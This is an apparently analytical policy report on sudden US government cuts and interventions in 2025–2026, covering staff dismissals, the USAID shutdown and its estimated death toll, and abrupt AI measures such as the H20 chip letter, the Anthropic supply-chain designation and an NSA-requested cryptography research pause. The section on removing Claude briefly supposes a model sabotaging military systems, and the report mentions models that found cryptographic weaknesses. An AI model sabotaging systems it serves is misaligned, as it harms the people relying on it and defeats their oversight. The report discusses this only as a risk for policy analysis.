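GAO calculated that the salaries and benefits of the staff on leave cost between $28.5 million and $38 million by mid-December. The range is wide because the department would say only that it was paying "nearly $1 million per week". If the department had ended their employment in June as planned, the cost would have been between $8.25 million and $11 million. The courts had stopped the department only from dismissing the staff. OPB's *The Education Department's efforts to fire staff cost over $28 million* (2026) reported that the department itself prohibited them from returning to work.

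The numbers also don't fit the claim that the office kept up. Between 11 March and 23 September it received 9,269 complaints and resolved 7,072, so it fell behind by about 2,200. It dismissed 90 percent of the complaints it resolved and settled the other 719 in some other way, such as by a voluntary agreement. A dismissal can be proper, and the office's manual lists more than 15 grounds for one. Dismissal rates had also been rising for years, from 49 percent in 2010–11 to 81 percent in 2019–20, according to an earlier GAO report on school bullying. But dismissing a complaint generally takes less work than investigating it, so the number of resolved complaints is weak evidence that a smaller office could do the same job.

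Department officials said they recalled the staff in December to help with existing complaints. The department's inspector general found that the department-wide layoffs had hindered work that Congress requires (Newhouse, 2026, *Education Department layoffs hindered congressionally mandated activities, inspector general reports*).

It is unknown whether the layoffs would have saved money. Under government guidance, the department was supposed to write down the expected costs and savings beforehand, but officials said they had given the White House budget office the information orally. When GAO recommended a written estimate, the department replied that the matter was moot because the layoffs had been cancelled.

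### Winning too late

Courts had more trouble helping the probationary employees, who lost their jobs much faster. Agencies dismissed more than 25,000 of them in early 2025, according to agency legal declarations cited by Newsday. Twenty-two agencies later reported only 6,697 such dismissals to GAO for the whole year, probably in large part because many people got their jobs back.

On 13 March 2025 Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, ordered agencies to offer thousands of dismissed employees their jobs back. Michigan Public reported that Alsup said the government had blamed the employees' performance "when they know good and well that is a lie". A court in Maryland also ordered reinstatements, in a lawsuit brought by a group of states.

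Neither order lasted. In April the Supreme Court set Alsup's order aside on technical grounds, without deciding whether the dismissals were legal. Higher courts also suspended the Maryland order. In September an appeals court ruled that the states had no legal right (standing) to bring the case, and the Maryland court then dismissed it, according to GAO.

In his final decision on 12 September, Alsup ruled that OPM had acted unlawfully in directing other agencies to dismiss their staff, but he did not order the agencies to take anyone back. Bloomberg Government's *California Judge Near Retirement Contends With Shadow Docket* (2025) reports that Alsup would normally have done so, but believed the Supreme Court would overrule him. The justices had signalled this through their emergency docket, where they decide urgent requests quickly and often with little explanation.

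Alsup also thought that "too much water has now passed under the bridge", according to Government Executive (2025). Some employees had found new jobs, and some agencies had reorganised. He instead ordered 19 agencies to correct the employees' personnel files by 14 November, HR Grapevine (2025) reported. The government also had to tell each person that the dismissal had not been for poor performance, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *OPM directs federal agencies to fire recently hired (probationary) employees*. These corrections could help people looking for work but didn't replace seven months of pay.

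Even this limited victory could be reversed. In August 2026 the government asked an appeals court to overturn the ruling, arguing that Alsup's court had no jurisdiction and that the workers were "simply out of luck", according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*.

Other employees took their cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the independent body that hears federal workers' appeals. Doubleday (2026), in *Fired DHS, Interior probationary workers challenge MSPB ruling*, reported that the board ruled it had no jurisdiction over them either. The employees have appealed that ruling. OPM has proposed to take over such appeals, and says that probationary employees have no right of appeal until its rule is final.

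Delay can determine the outcome of a case like this. When a higher court suspends a reinstatement order, the dismissals stay in effect while the case continues. Meanwhile, the dismissed employees look for other work, and their agency reassigns their duties or does without. By the time a judge rules on whether the dismissals were legal, the jobs may no longer exist and the employees may not want to return. Refusing to suspend the order is disruptive too, because an agency may have to take people back and then remove them again if it wins on appeal. Roughly this happened to the 85 civil rights staff.

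By contrast, Congress cancelled the layoffs made during the October 2025 shutdown before the 60-day notice period had run out, so the people who had received notices were still employees. In September 2026, long after Congress had saved those jobs, the unions that had sued over the layoffs reached a settlement in principle with the administration, according to Law360's *Unions, Feds Reach Deal In Gov't Shutdown Layoffs Suit*.

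An emergency AI order could easily end before a court rules on it. Alsup's reinstatement order came about four weeks after the main wave of dismissals, which is quick for a court. The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline lasted 18 days. A company with good lawyers might get a hearing sooner than the probationary employees did, but a judge would be reluctant to overrule officials who said lives were at stake.

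### What came back

Cutting first and correcting later worked best when the damage showed up quickly and the people who could fix it were still there. At a Social Security call centre in Pennsylvania, managers told more than 40 computer support staff to request a transfer or face possible dismissal. Nearly all of them requested one and sent their equipment to headquarters in Baltimore. Then a document scanner broke, and a public helpline employee couldn't take calls for three days because her computer needed repair. After three days, the agency told the union it had reversed the decision, and the support staff got their equipment and old jobs back.

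Office leases were also fairly easy to restore. In March 2025 DOGE's list had 679 leases, and the General Services Administration (GSA) had sent termination notices to all the landlords. Agencies then asked to keep many of the offices, and GSA approved most of the requests. By October the list was down to 264 leases, of which 108 were already set to end before DOGE existed. But at least one landlord refused to let the government withdraw its notice, so the government had to sign a new lease at over $1.5 million more a year, with a fixed term of five years. That will cost at least $7.5 million, nearly a quarter of the $31.8 million in savings that GAO could establish for all the terminated leases.

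Contracts could restart too, though sometimes on worse terms, as with the counterintelligence agency's replacement contract.

Agencies found it harder to get people back than to restore offices. The Internal Revenue Service told managers on a Monday in May 2025 that all its dismissed probationary staff would return that Friday, and warned that some might not have a desk or a laptop. The Food and Drug Administration gave nearly 50 people in its Office of Regulatory Policy one day's notice to return. One employee there told the Post that it felt "like a funeral". She said she had come back only because she hadn't found another job, and was still looking.

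A safety inspector at the Agriculture Department lost their job one weekend and got it back by Monday. The reversal was complete on paper, but when the department offered early retirement in April, the inspector took it. Former colleagues soon called to ask whether the inspector would return, because the department wanted to fill the job again. The inspector told the Post, "I'm not risking it again."

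Agencies that couldn't get experienced people back had to cover the work with the staff they had left. The housing department's disaster recovery grants division went from 936 employees to 560 in about four months, mostly through resignations, and 13 of its field offices had two people or fewer. The department asked the division's remaining employees to volunteer for reassignment to cover the gaps. It could hire replacements, but they wouldn't have 20 years' knowledge of the programme.

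When data collection is interrupted, the missed data can be lost for good. After early retirements and dismissals at the National Weather Service, some offices could not launch as many weather balloons, which forecasters use to measure conditions high in the atmosphere. In June 2025 the service got permission to advertise 126 jobs. New staff can launch more balloons, but they can't recover the measurements that were missed. Cancelled school surveys leave the same kind of gap.

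The civil rights layoffs were unusually easy to undo because the department had kept paying people. In late November 2025, 247 of the 299 employees it had sent home eight months earlier were still on its staff. The department never told GAO how many eventually went back to work, but they still had jobs to return to, which Alsup could not give the probationary workers. A government that closed an AI laboratory in an emergency would also have to decide whether to keep paying the staff. A model's files can be stored unchanged for months, but the engineers who understand it would start looking for other jobs within days unless someone kept paying them. Officials who want to be able to reopen the laboratory should therefore expect to pay for some idle time.

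## Whom did the sudden end of US foreign aid harm?

When the administration closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID), much of the harm fell on people in poor countries whom nobody had meant to target. The domestic cuts mainly hurt federal employees and the people who used their services. Closing USAID caused the most unintended harm of any of the 2025 cuts, though estimates of that harm differ enormously. Researchers have projected as many as 14 million extra deaths by 2030, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Elon Musk say that nobody has linked any deaths to the cuts.

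### From freeze to closure

USAID paid for health care, food, clean water and schooling in more than 100 countries, largely through charities, companies and UN bodies known as implementing partners. The administration said the agency had misspent billions and had "little to show since the end of the Cold War", according to Michigan Public's *Study* (2025). Tozzi (2026), defending the closure in *America First Foreign Assistance Wins on the 1 Year Anniversary*, criticises high overheads, contracts that kept going to Washington insiders, and programmes that promoted rich countries' ideological agendas. These are reasons to cancel or rewrite many awards, but they don't explain why clinics had to stop work within a week.

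On 20 January 2025 Trump suspended most foreign aid. On 24 January the government ordered partners to stop work on existing awards, with limited exceptions. It soon issued waivers for life-saving humanitarian aid and some HIV services. Rubio became USAID's acting head on 3 February, and on 10 March the administration announced that it would cancel 83 percent of the agency's programmes. The State Department took over the rest on 1 July. By then the government had dismissed well over 10,000 people, according to a Reuters report (Lewis 2026).

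According to *Financing the transition*, a peer-reviewed paper, US funding for health aid fell in 2025 by 67 percent, or more than $9 billion. The government cancelled about four in five of roughly 770 global health awards.

The State Department was not ready to manage the aid programs it took over from USAID. Its inspector general's *Evaluation of the Department of State's Administration of Foreign Assistance Programs* (2026) covers 1,504 former USAID awards that the department held in September 2025. The government had committed $51.5 billion to them and had already paid out about $41 billion. Of the 16 offices that answered the inspector general's questionnaire, five had never managed foreign aid. The Africa bureau asked for 732 new positions and got 232. Another 113 awards, worth about $907 million, had no office assigned to them.

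The department also had to rewrite the awards' terms because they cited USAID's rules. It formally published its guidance on 15 December and gave offices until 30 January 2026 to finish. By that deadline, at least 639 of the awards had passed their end dates.

USAID still exists in law because Congress has not abolished it, but it has stopped doing some basic things the law requires. It issued no annual financial report for 2025, so its inspector general could not carry out a mandatory review of its payments, according to USAID OIG's *Review of USAID’s Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019*.

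### Why the waiver often failed

The waiver for life-saving aid should have prevented the worst harm, but partners could use it only if an official confirmed that their work qualified and USAID paid its bills. The administration was removing those officials and blocking the payment systems.

On Sunday 2 March, USAID put Nicholas Enrich, its acting head of global health, on leave, and he released several memos he had written about the waiver, according to Axios' *USAID official warns of toll Trump's foreign aid cuts will have* (2025). In one memo, which Law & Crime quotes, he blames political leaders at USAID, the State Department and DOGE. He cites their refusal to pay for completed work, restrictions on access to the payment systems, and "ever-changing guidance as to what qualifies as 'lifesaving'" and who had to approve it. Another memo records that the global health staff shrank from 783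 on 20 January to fewer than 70 on the day he released it, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *U.S.A.I.D Memos Detail Human Costs of Cuts to Foreign Aid* (2025).

In later testimony for a Senate roundtable, Enrich said that USAID had processed almost no payments for the life-saving work. Many partners could not operate even when they still had a valid award. A waiver allowed them to continue working but did not provide the money to pay staff such as nurses.

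Enrich was in open conflict with the people he blamed, so his account needs support from other sources. USAID's inspector general provided some in a warning issued on 10 February. About 90 percent of the humanitarian bureau's staff were on leave or furlough, and some 500,000 metric tons of food was at sea or awaiting shipment. Rubio had issued a waiver for emergency food aid, but it did not cover the fund that had paid for this food. The inspector general estimated that $489 million of food aid was at risk of spoiling or going astray, according to Agri-Pulse's *Gutting of USAID, funding suspension leaves food aid vulnerable, inspector general says*. The amount that actually spoiled may be much smaller.

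USAID's inspector general, Paul Martin, also warned that oversight of $8.2 billion in unspent humanitarian aid was "largely nonoperational", according to AP's *Trump's dismantling of USAID means billions in unspent aid now lack oversight* (2025). The White House fired him the next day, according to Straight Arrow News' *USAID inspector general fired by Trump*.

Sometimes aid continued without monitoring. In *Three Feet Away*, the newsletter writer ruraleducator quotes a later inspector general's report on Sudan, which was in a civil war. USAID ordered its only monitor on the ground to stop work, although 35 humanitarian awards worth $1.04 billion were still active. Nobody replaced the monitor for four months.

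The waiver was also narrow. Its definition of life-saving work left out water and sanitation, according to the Center for Global Development's *Cholera in Africa*, although cholera spreads through dirty water.

Exceptions to an emergency AI order could fail for the same reasons. Suppose officials ordered a developer to withdraw a model from everyone except hospitals. Someone would have to work out which customers were hospitals, and the developer's engineers would have to restore access for those customers alone. If officials also sent the engineers home or closed the developer's cloud account, the hospitals would have no access either. Officials could test the exception beforehand by asking the developer to show that one exempt customer could still connect after a trial cut-off.

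### What the models estimate

The most famous estimate of deaths comes from *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* by Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues (2025), published in the medical journal The Lancet. They first compared death rates with USAID spending per person in 133 countries and territories from 2001 to 2021. They sorted the spending into four bands, the lowest up to $1.96 a year and the highest from $7.10.

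The study used Poisson regression, a standard method for analysing counts such as deaths. It compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of lasting differences such as geography, and adjusted for things that change, including income, sanitation and health spending. Death rates were 15 percent lower in the highest band of USAID funding than in the lowest (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 22 percent), and death rates among children under five were 32 percent lower. From these results, the study calculated that USAID had prevented about 92 million deaths. As a check, it repeated the analysis for deaths from injuries, which aid should affect much less, and found no significant link.

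They then simulated two futures, one in which USAID funding stayed at its 2023 level and one in which it fell by 83 percent in 2025 and was zero from 2026 to 2030. The second had 14.05 million more deaths by 2030 (uncertainty range 8.5 million to 19.7 million), including 4.5 million among young children.

The scenario itself was wrong in some ways, which that range doesn't account for. The government announced that it would cancel 83 percent of programmes, which is not the same as 83 percent of the money. For HIV, leaked lists suggested that it had cancelled 71 percent of USAID's awards, but these made up only about 24 percent of planned funding for the whole US HIV programme. USAID handled roughly 60 percent of that programme's direct aid to countries, so USAID may have lost about 40 percent of its HIV money. Funding also did not fall to zero in 2026, because the State Department kept some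 of the awards going. The two simulated futures differ only in USAID funding, so they don't account for the possibility that other governments would step in.

Cavalcanti and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prove cause and effect. Countries that received a lot of US aid may have been improving for other reasons that the data don't capture.

Aaron Brown, a professor at New York University, called the projection "patently absurd" and said the study credited USAID with the entire fall in world mortality over two decades (The College Fix, *NYU professor challenges 'patently absurd' claim USAID cuts will kill 14 million*). The study doesn't say that. It credits USAID with preventing deaths equal to 7 percent of all deaths in the period, and it says that other donors and local governments may have had similar or greater effects. Still, a 15 percent drop in deaths from all causes is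 a lot to credit to one donor.

An online post, *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts*, also questioned the result. A reader objected that the post left out all 14 of the study's control variables and looked only at deaths from all causes, both of which make a real effect harder to detect. The objection is sound, so the post is weak evidence against the study. A better test would keep the controls and vary them one at a time.

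Other researchers have produced lower figures for the first year. The Center for Global Development (2025), a Washington think tank, first estimated that the cancelled programmes could lead to 500,000 to 700,000 extra deaths a year. In *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, Kenny and Sandefur (2025) revised this using spending data to the end of the fiscal year, giving one range of deaths based on the fall in spending and a higher one based on the fall in new commitments. Devex's *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end* reports another estimate, by Brooke Nichols of Boston University.

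| Estimate | What it covers | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Cavalcanti and colleagues | All USAID funding, 2025 only | 1.8 million |
| Cavalcanti and colleagues | All USAID funding, 2025 to 2030 | 14.1 million |
| Kenny and Sandefur | Fall in money spent | 500,000 to 1 million |
| Kenny and Sandefur | Fall in money committed | 670,000 to 1.6 million |
| Nichols | USAID health programmes, to early 2026 | More than 787,000 |

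Davide Rasella, who co-wrote the Lancet study, told Devex that it was important that independent groups were reaching similar answers. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because they all estimated how many deaths should follow from the loss of money or services rather than counting deaths. If poor countries coped better than expected, all the estimates could be too high.

### What researchers have measured

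The best field data are on HIV. USAID was one of two main agencies that delivered the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, the US programme that supports HIV services in 55 countries. Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze*, studied records from 31,628 clinics and community sites. The government officially released data for only the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year, but it had earlier published all four quarters by accident.

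The number of people on HIV drugs fell by 1.3 percent between July–September 2024 and the same months of 2025, to 20.1 million. This drop was surprisingly small, given that soon after the freeze 86 percent of the programme's partners had expected their clients to lose access to the drugs within a month.

Treatment was interrupted, though. At sites that reported in every quarter, about 353,000 fewer people were on treatment in January–March 2025 than in the previous three months, a drop of 2.3 percent. Six months later the number had fully recovered. Some of the drop may reflect poor record-keeping during the freeze, because the data don't distinguish a true zero from a missing number. Other sites stopped reporting altogether. They had been treating about 442,000 people, and no one knows what happened to all of them, though some may have moved to new sites.

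Testing and new treatment declined more. Honermann and colleagues published quarterly totals that allow each quarter to be compared with the same quarter a year earlier, again at sites that reported throughout.

| Quarter | HIV tests | People starting treatment |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 (before the freeze) | +7% | −11% |
| January–March 2025 | −15% | −26% |
| April–June 2025 | −6% | −15% |
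| July–September 2025 | −8% | −12% |

The freeze almost certainly caused the sharp drop in early 2025. It may not explain the whole decline in the number of people starting treatment, because that decline began before Trump took office. Testing had been growing until the freeze, and in the last quarter it was still lower than a year earlier. Across all sites, the programme also lost 24 percent of its health workers (62,541 people), and a third fewer people started taking drugs that prevent infection.

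An estimated 570,000 people died of AIDS-related illnesses in 2025. Deaths were at their lowest level in more than 30 years, even though international funding for HIV had fallen by 18 percent, according to *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) by UNAIDS, the UN's HIV agency. In a separate summary, UNAIDS (2026) explained that countries had used their own money to protect treatment.

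The fall in AIDS deaths makes the Lancet projection look too high for 2025. HIV accounted for about 28 percent of the deaths that Cavalcanti and colleagues credited USAID with preventing. If the same share applied to their projection, the cuts would have caused roughly 490,000 extra AIDS deaths in 2025. Only about 80,000 people would then have died of AIDS that year without the cuts, which is not believable. The cuts may still have killed people, because deaths might have fallen further without them.

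The later years are harder to judge. Someone who caught HIV in 2025 because a prevention service closed would not usually die of it for years. Frontline AIDS's *UNAIDS report raises urgent questions as global HIV response is hit* also urges caution about the 2025 figures, because with far fewer tests, the full effect of the cuts may not be visible yet.

There is less evidence on other diseases. African countries reported 3,561 cholera deaths by early July 2025, more than in previous years, according to the Center for Global Development. The US had cancelled 22 water and sanitation contracts. But Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Sudan and South Sudan accounted for nearly all the deaths, and in three of those countries war and displacement had already made outbreaks likely. The cuts may have made the outbreaks worse, but the data can't show by how much.

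The evidence on violence is stronger. *Aiding peace or conflict?* (Rohner, Sunde and colleagues, 2026), published in Science, compared African regions that had relied heavily on USAID with regions that had not, covering 870 regions from March 2024 to November 2025. Conflict followed similar trends in both groups in the 11 months before the shutdown. Afterwards, the regions that had relied heavily on USAID had about 12.3 percent more conflict events and 7.3 percent more battles than would otherwise have been expected, according to Harris Public Policy's *Sudden USAID cuts fueled rising conflict across Africa, new study finds* (2026). The effect was smaller in countries with stronger limits on their leaders' power.

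The researchers think the suddenness mattered because people who lose their income before they can find another have less to lose by joining an armed group. Defense One's *USAID’s abrupt shutdown increased violence in Africa, study shows* (2026) adds that well-planned reductions don't motivate armed groups in the same way. This is plausible, but the study mainly compared regions with more and less aid, not fast and slow cuts. A gradual withdrawal might have caused some of the same violence later.

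Reporters have traced individual deaths. *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (Daniel, Augustine and colleagues, 2026) describes three children who died after the funding stopped and whose parents say the loss of medical services played a part. The Associated Press (AP) found that more babies and pregnant women had died in Nepal after cuts to nutrition and prenatal care, and that children had died in Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia after cuts to food programmes. ABC News' *What to know about USAID* (2026) carried the AP's findings along with the State Department's reply that it had made aid more efficient, that the US still spent more on health and humanitarian aid than any other country, and that others should share the burden.

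None of that addresses whether people died. It is hard to prove that any one child would have lived if a clinic had stayed open, and we can't calculate a total from the reported cases. But the toll could be zero only if every one of these accounts were wrong and months of missing food and medicine had killed nobody. It is very probably at least in the thousands and could be in the hundreds of thousands.

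Researchers may never have a precise figure, partly because the cuts also eliminated the jobs of many workers who collected data on deaths. Kenny (2026), in *We Don’t Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts*, calls for representative surveys in places that depend on humanitarian aid. Such surveys would have been most useful if they had started before the freeze, because they could have recorded how many people were dying while the aid was still in place.

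## How have sudden limits on AI chips, suppliers and research worked out?

The US government has also acted abruptly on AI. Besides the June 2026 order that took two models offline, it has stopped sales of a chip to China, expelled an AI company from military work and asked laboratories to pause a line of research. It used a different kind of power each time, and the results varied a lot.

### Stopping a chip by letter

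Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which of them need an export licence, normally by publishing a rule that covers every exporter. The bureau can act much more quickly by sending one company an "is informed" letter to tell it that a particular product now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

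The company can apply for a licence, but the bureau can refuse or take months to answer, so the letter can work as a ban. The bureau doesn't have to publish the letter, and customers may learn of it only when the company tells its shareholders. In August 2022 the bureau used letters to stop Nvidia selling its best chips to China, six weeks before it issued a general rule. The law firm HSF Kramer warns that requirements imposed on single companies by letter are prone to sudden change or reversal.

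Nvidia kept designing weaker chips that the rules still allowed. One was the H20, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025). On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that selling the H20 to China would now require a licence too. The government's reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Nvidia's filing to investors, quoted by TipRanks. On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also covered a similar chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, Fortune (2025) reported.

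The move seems to have surprised many people. Shortly before the news broke, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained about reports that the Commerce Department had paused its plan to restrict the H20, according to Value the Markets' *Tech shares fall after Nvidia says new US controls on exports*. Nvidia's sales teams in China apparently didn't know about the requirement until the company announced it, according to Capital Brief's *Nvidia says new US licence rule on H20 exports triggers US$5.5bn charge*.

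Nvidia told investors to expect a charge of up to $5.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell and supplies it had agreed to buy. In May, Nvidia (2025) reported that the final charge was $4.5 billion.

The "indefinite" requirement worked as a ban for about three months. In July Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant licences, and in August Trump said the company would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Officials argued that it was better for Chinese companies to depend on American chips than on Huawei's. That may be right, but the payment did not reduce the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer.

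H20 sales didn't recover after the reversal. Chinese authorities had begun to discourage companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth between August and October 2025. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is considerably more powerful than the H20 his administration had restricted in April.

### What a sudden chip control reaches

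The letter stopped lawful sales quickly because Nvidia is one large company with a lot to lose by disobeying. It did not affect chips that were already in China. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in about the ten weeks before the letter. Some buyers were probably stockpiling, since the press was already reporting a coming restriction, but demand for AI chips in China was also growing quickly for other reasons.

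According to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a policy group argued at the time that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, was running H20s at a site for training a large AI model, and that this probably broke earlier US limits on chips for supercomputers. If the group was right, the government restricted H20 sales after the chips were already being used in the way it feared.

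Smuggling weakens chip controls further. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. The wide range shows how little is known about where the chips go. In December 2025 federal prosecutors said they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips more powerful than the H20.

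There is still a good argument for imposing such controls suddenly, by letter, because advance notice gives buyers time to stock up. But developers can keep using the chips they already have, so a ban on new ones is most useful against a danger a year or two away, such as a training run that needs far more chips than the developer owns.

The government also abandoned or suspended two broader rules. President Joe Biden's administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. The rule would have required licences to send advanced chips to most of the world. It also put some model weights under export control for the first time. The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May, two days before companies were due to start complying.

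The other rule, which took effect in September 2025, automatically extended the restrictions on blacklisted foreign firms to any company in which those firms held at least half the shares. Less than two weeks later, China announced broad controls on its exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need. The two governments agreed a trade truce on 30 October, and in November the Commerce Department suspended its rule for a year.

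### Removing a supplier

Claude is a family of AI models made by the company Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

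In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if the company refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without its restrictions on use.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using its technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Neither man cited a law, according to the law firm Willkie (2026).

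Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, using two separate procurement laws, as Anthropic (2026) noted in a court brief. The designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Anthropic was the first US company to receive it publicly, according to CGTN (2026).

On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That made the deadline 2 September. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic but required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

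The Pentagon was slow to remove Claude because the model was part of so many systems, including Maven, a platform the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the classified work was nearly ready to move. The department had stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October, about a month after its deadline, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of a BBC report.

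The department took seven months to remove a product it had called a significant risk. If Claude had been sabotaging military systems, that would have been far too long. The order to keep supplying Claude suggests that officials were more worried about losing it than about what it might do. Anthropic could not have switched off the copies that run in national security systems, because it has no access to them.

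### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because disputes under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March. According to SupplyChainBrain, this allowed Anthropic to keep working with other agencies while the case continued.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The memo's main argument was that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once it was in military systems. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude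 was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, which left only its argument that it could not trust the company.

Lin also pointed out that Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", she wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

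The federal appeals court in Washington, however, refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in the continued use of Claude. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November.

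The government's point about control is reasonable, because a military can't easily plan around a supplier that decides which lawful operations its software may support. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said in April that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the department should have done that, instead of using a label that the government typically reserves for companies from hostile countries.

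The choice of tool affected people outside the department. The designation stopped contractors using Claude on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk, but a contractor can find it hard to keep a product out of only one part of its business. After the September ruling, lawyers advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the industry association CCIA called the decision troubling and warned that it created uncertainty for contractors.

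Anthropic could still win the rehearing, but the department has already moved its work to other companies. The probationary employees had much the same problem when a judge finally ruled their dismissals unlawful.

### Asking laboratories to stop

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and, to a lesser extent, Google told US officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), they had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it, since the companies are responsible for their own security.

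The New York Times revealed the NSA's request on 3 December. The NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added that Google had paused too. Its unnamed sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had stopped in November.

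On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) saying that each, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

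The statement did not mention a pause, but it warned that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This looks like polite disagreement with the NSA. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating and said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies carry out such sensitive work.

It's hard to tell how fully the companies complied. Reuters' sources said all three had paused, but VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether they all had. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not answer Reuters' questions. Nobody has published the request, so outsiders can't check what it covered or when it ends.

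The pause also delays American research. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates concern AI models in general, so they don't show how close Chinese laboratories are to finding the same weaknesses. But a pause that binds only American companies becomes less useful the longer it lasts. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

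Soghoian is probably right about the long run. A delay of a few months could still help if banks, browser makers and governments used it to adopt encryption that the new methods don't threaten. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged them to do so, and Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sped up their plans. Anthropic and OpenAI now expect to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

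The warning was confusing. The NSA and two other federal bodies said that day there was no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice described the discoveries as "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price.

### Orders and requests compared

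| | H20 letter | Ban on Anthropic | Cryptography request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export control law | Two procurement laws | None made public |
| Speed | Lawful sales stopped within days | Seven months to remove Claude from the military | Work stopped by October or November |
| Compliance | Nvidia obeyed, but China kept the chips it had | The department missed its own deadline | Three companies paused, according to Reuters' sources |
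| Side effects | A $4.5 billion charge for Nvidia | Lawyers told contractors to consider dropping Claude | Research that could help defenders stopped too |
| Durability | About three months | Partly in force after nine months | Still in force in early December |

Speed depended mainly on who had to do the work. Nvidia only had to stop shipping a product, while the Defense Department had to find Claude in its own systems, test replacements and move classified work to them. An order to withdraw an AI model would probably take effect quickly, as the H20 letter did, if the developer ran the model on computers it controlled. It would take effect slowly wherever customers ran their own copies or had built important systems around the model.

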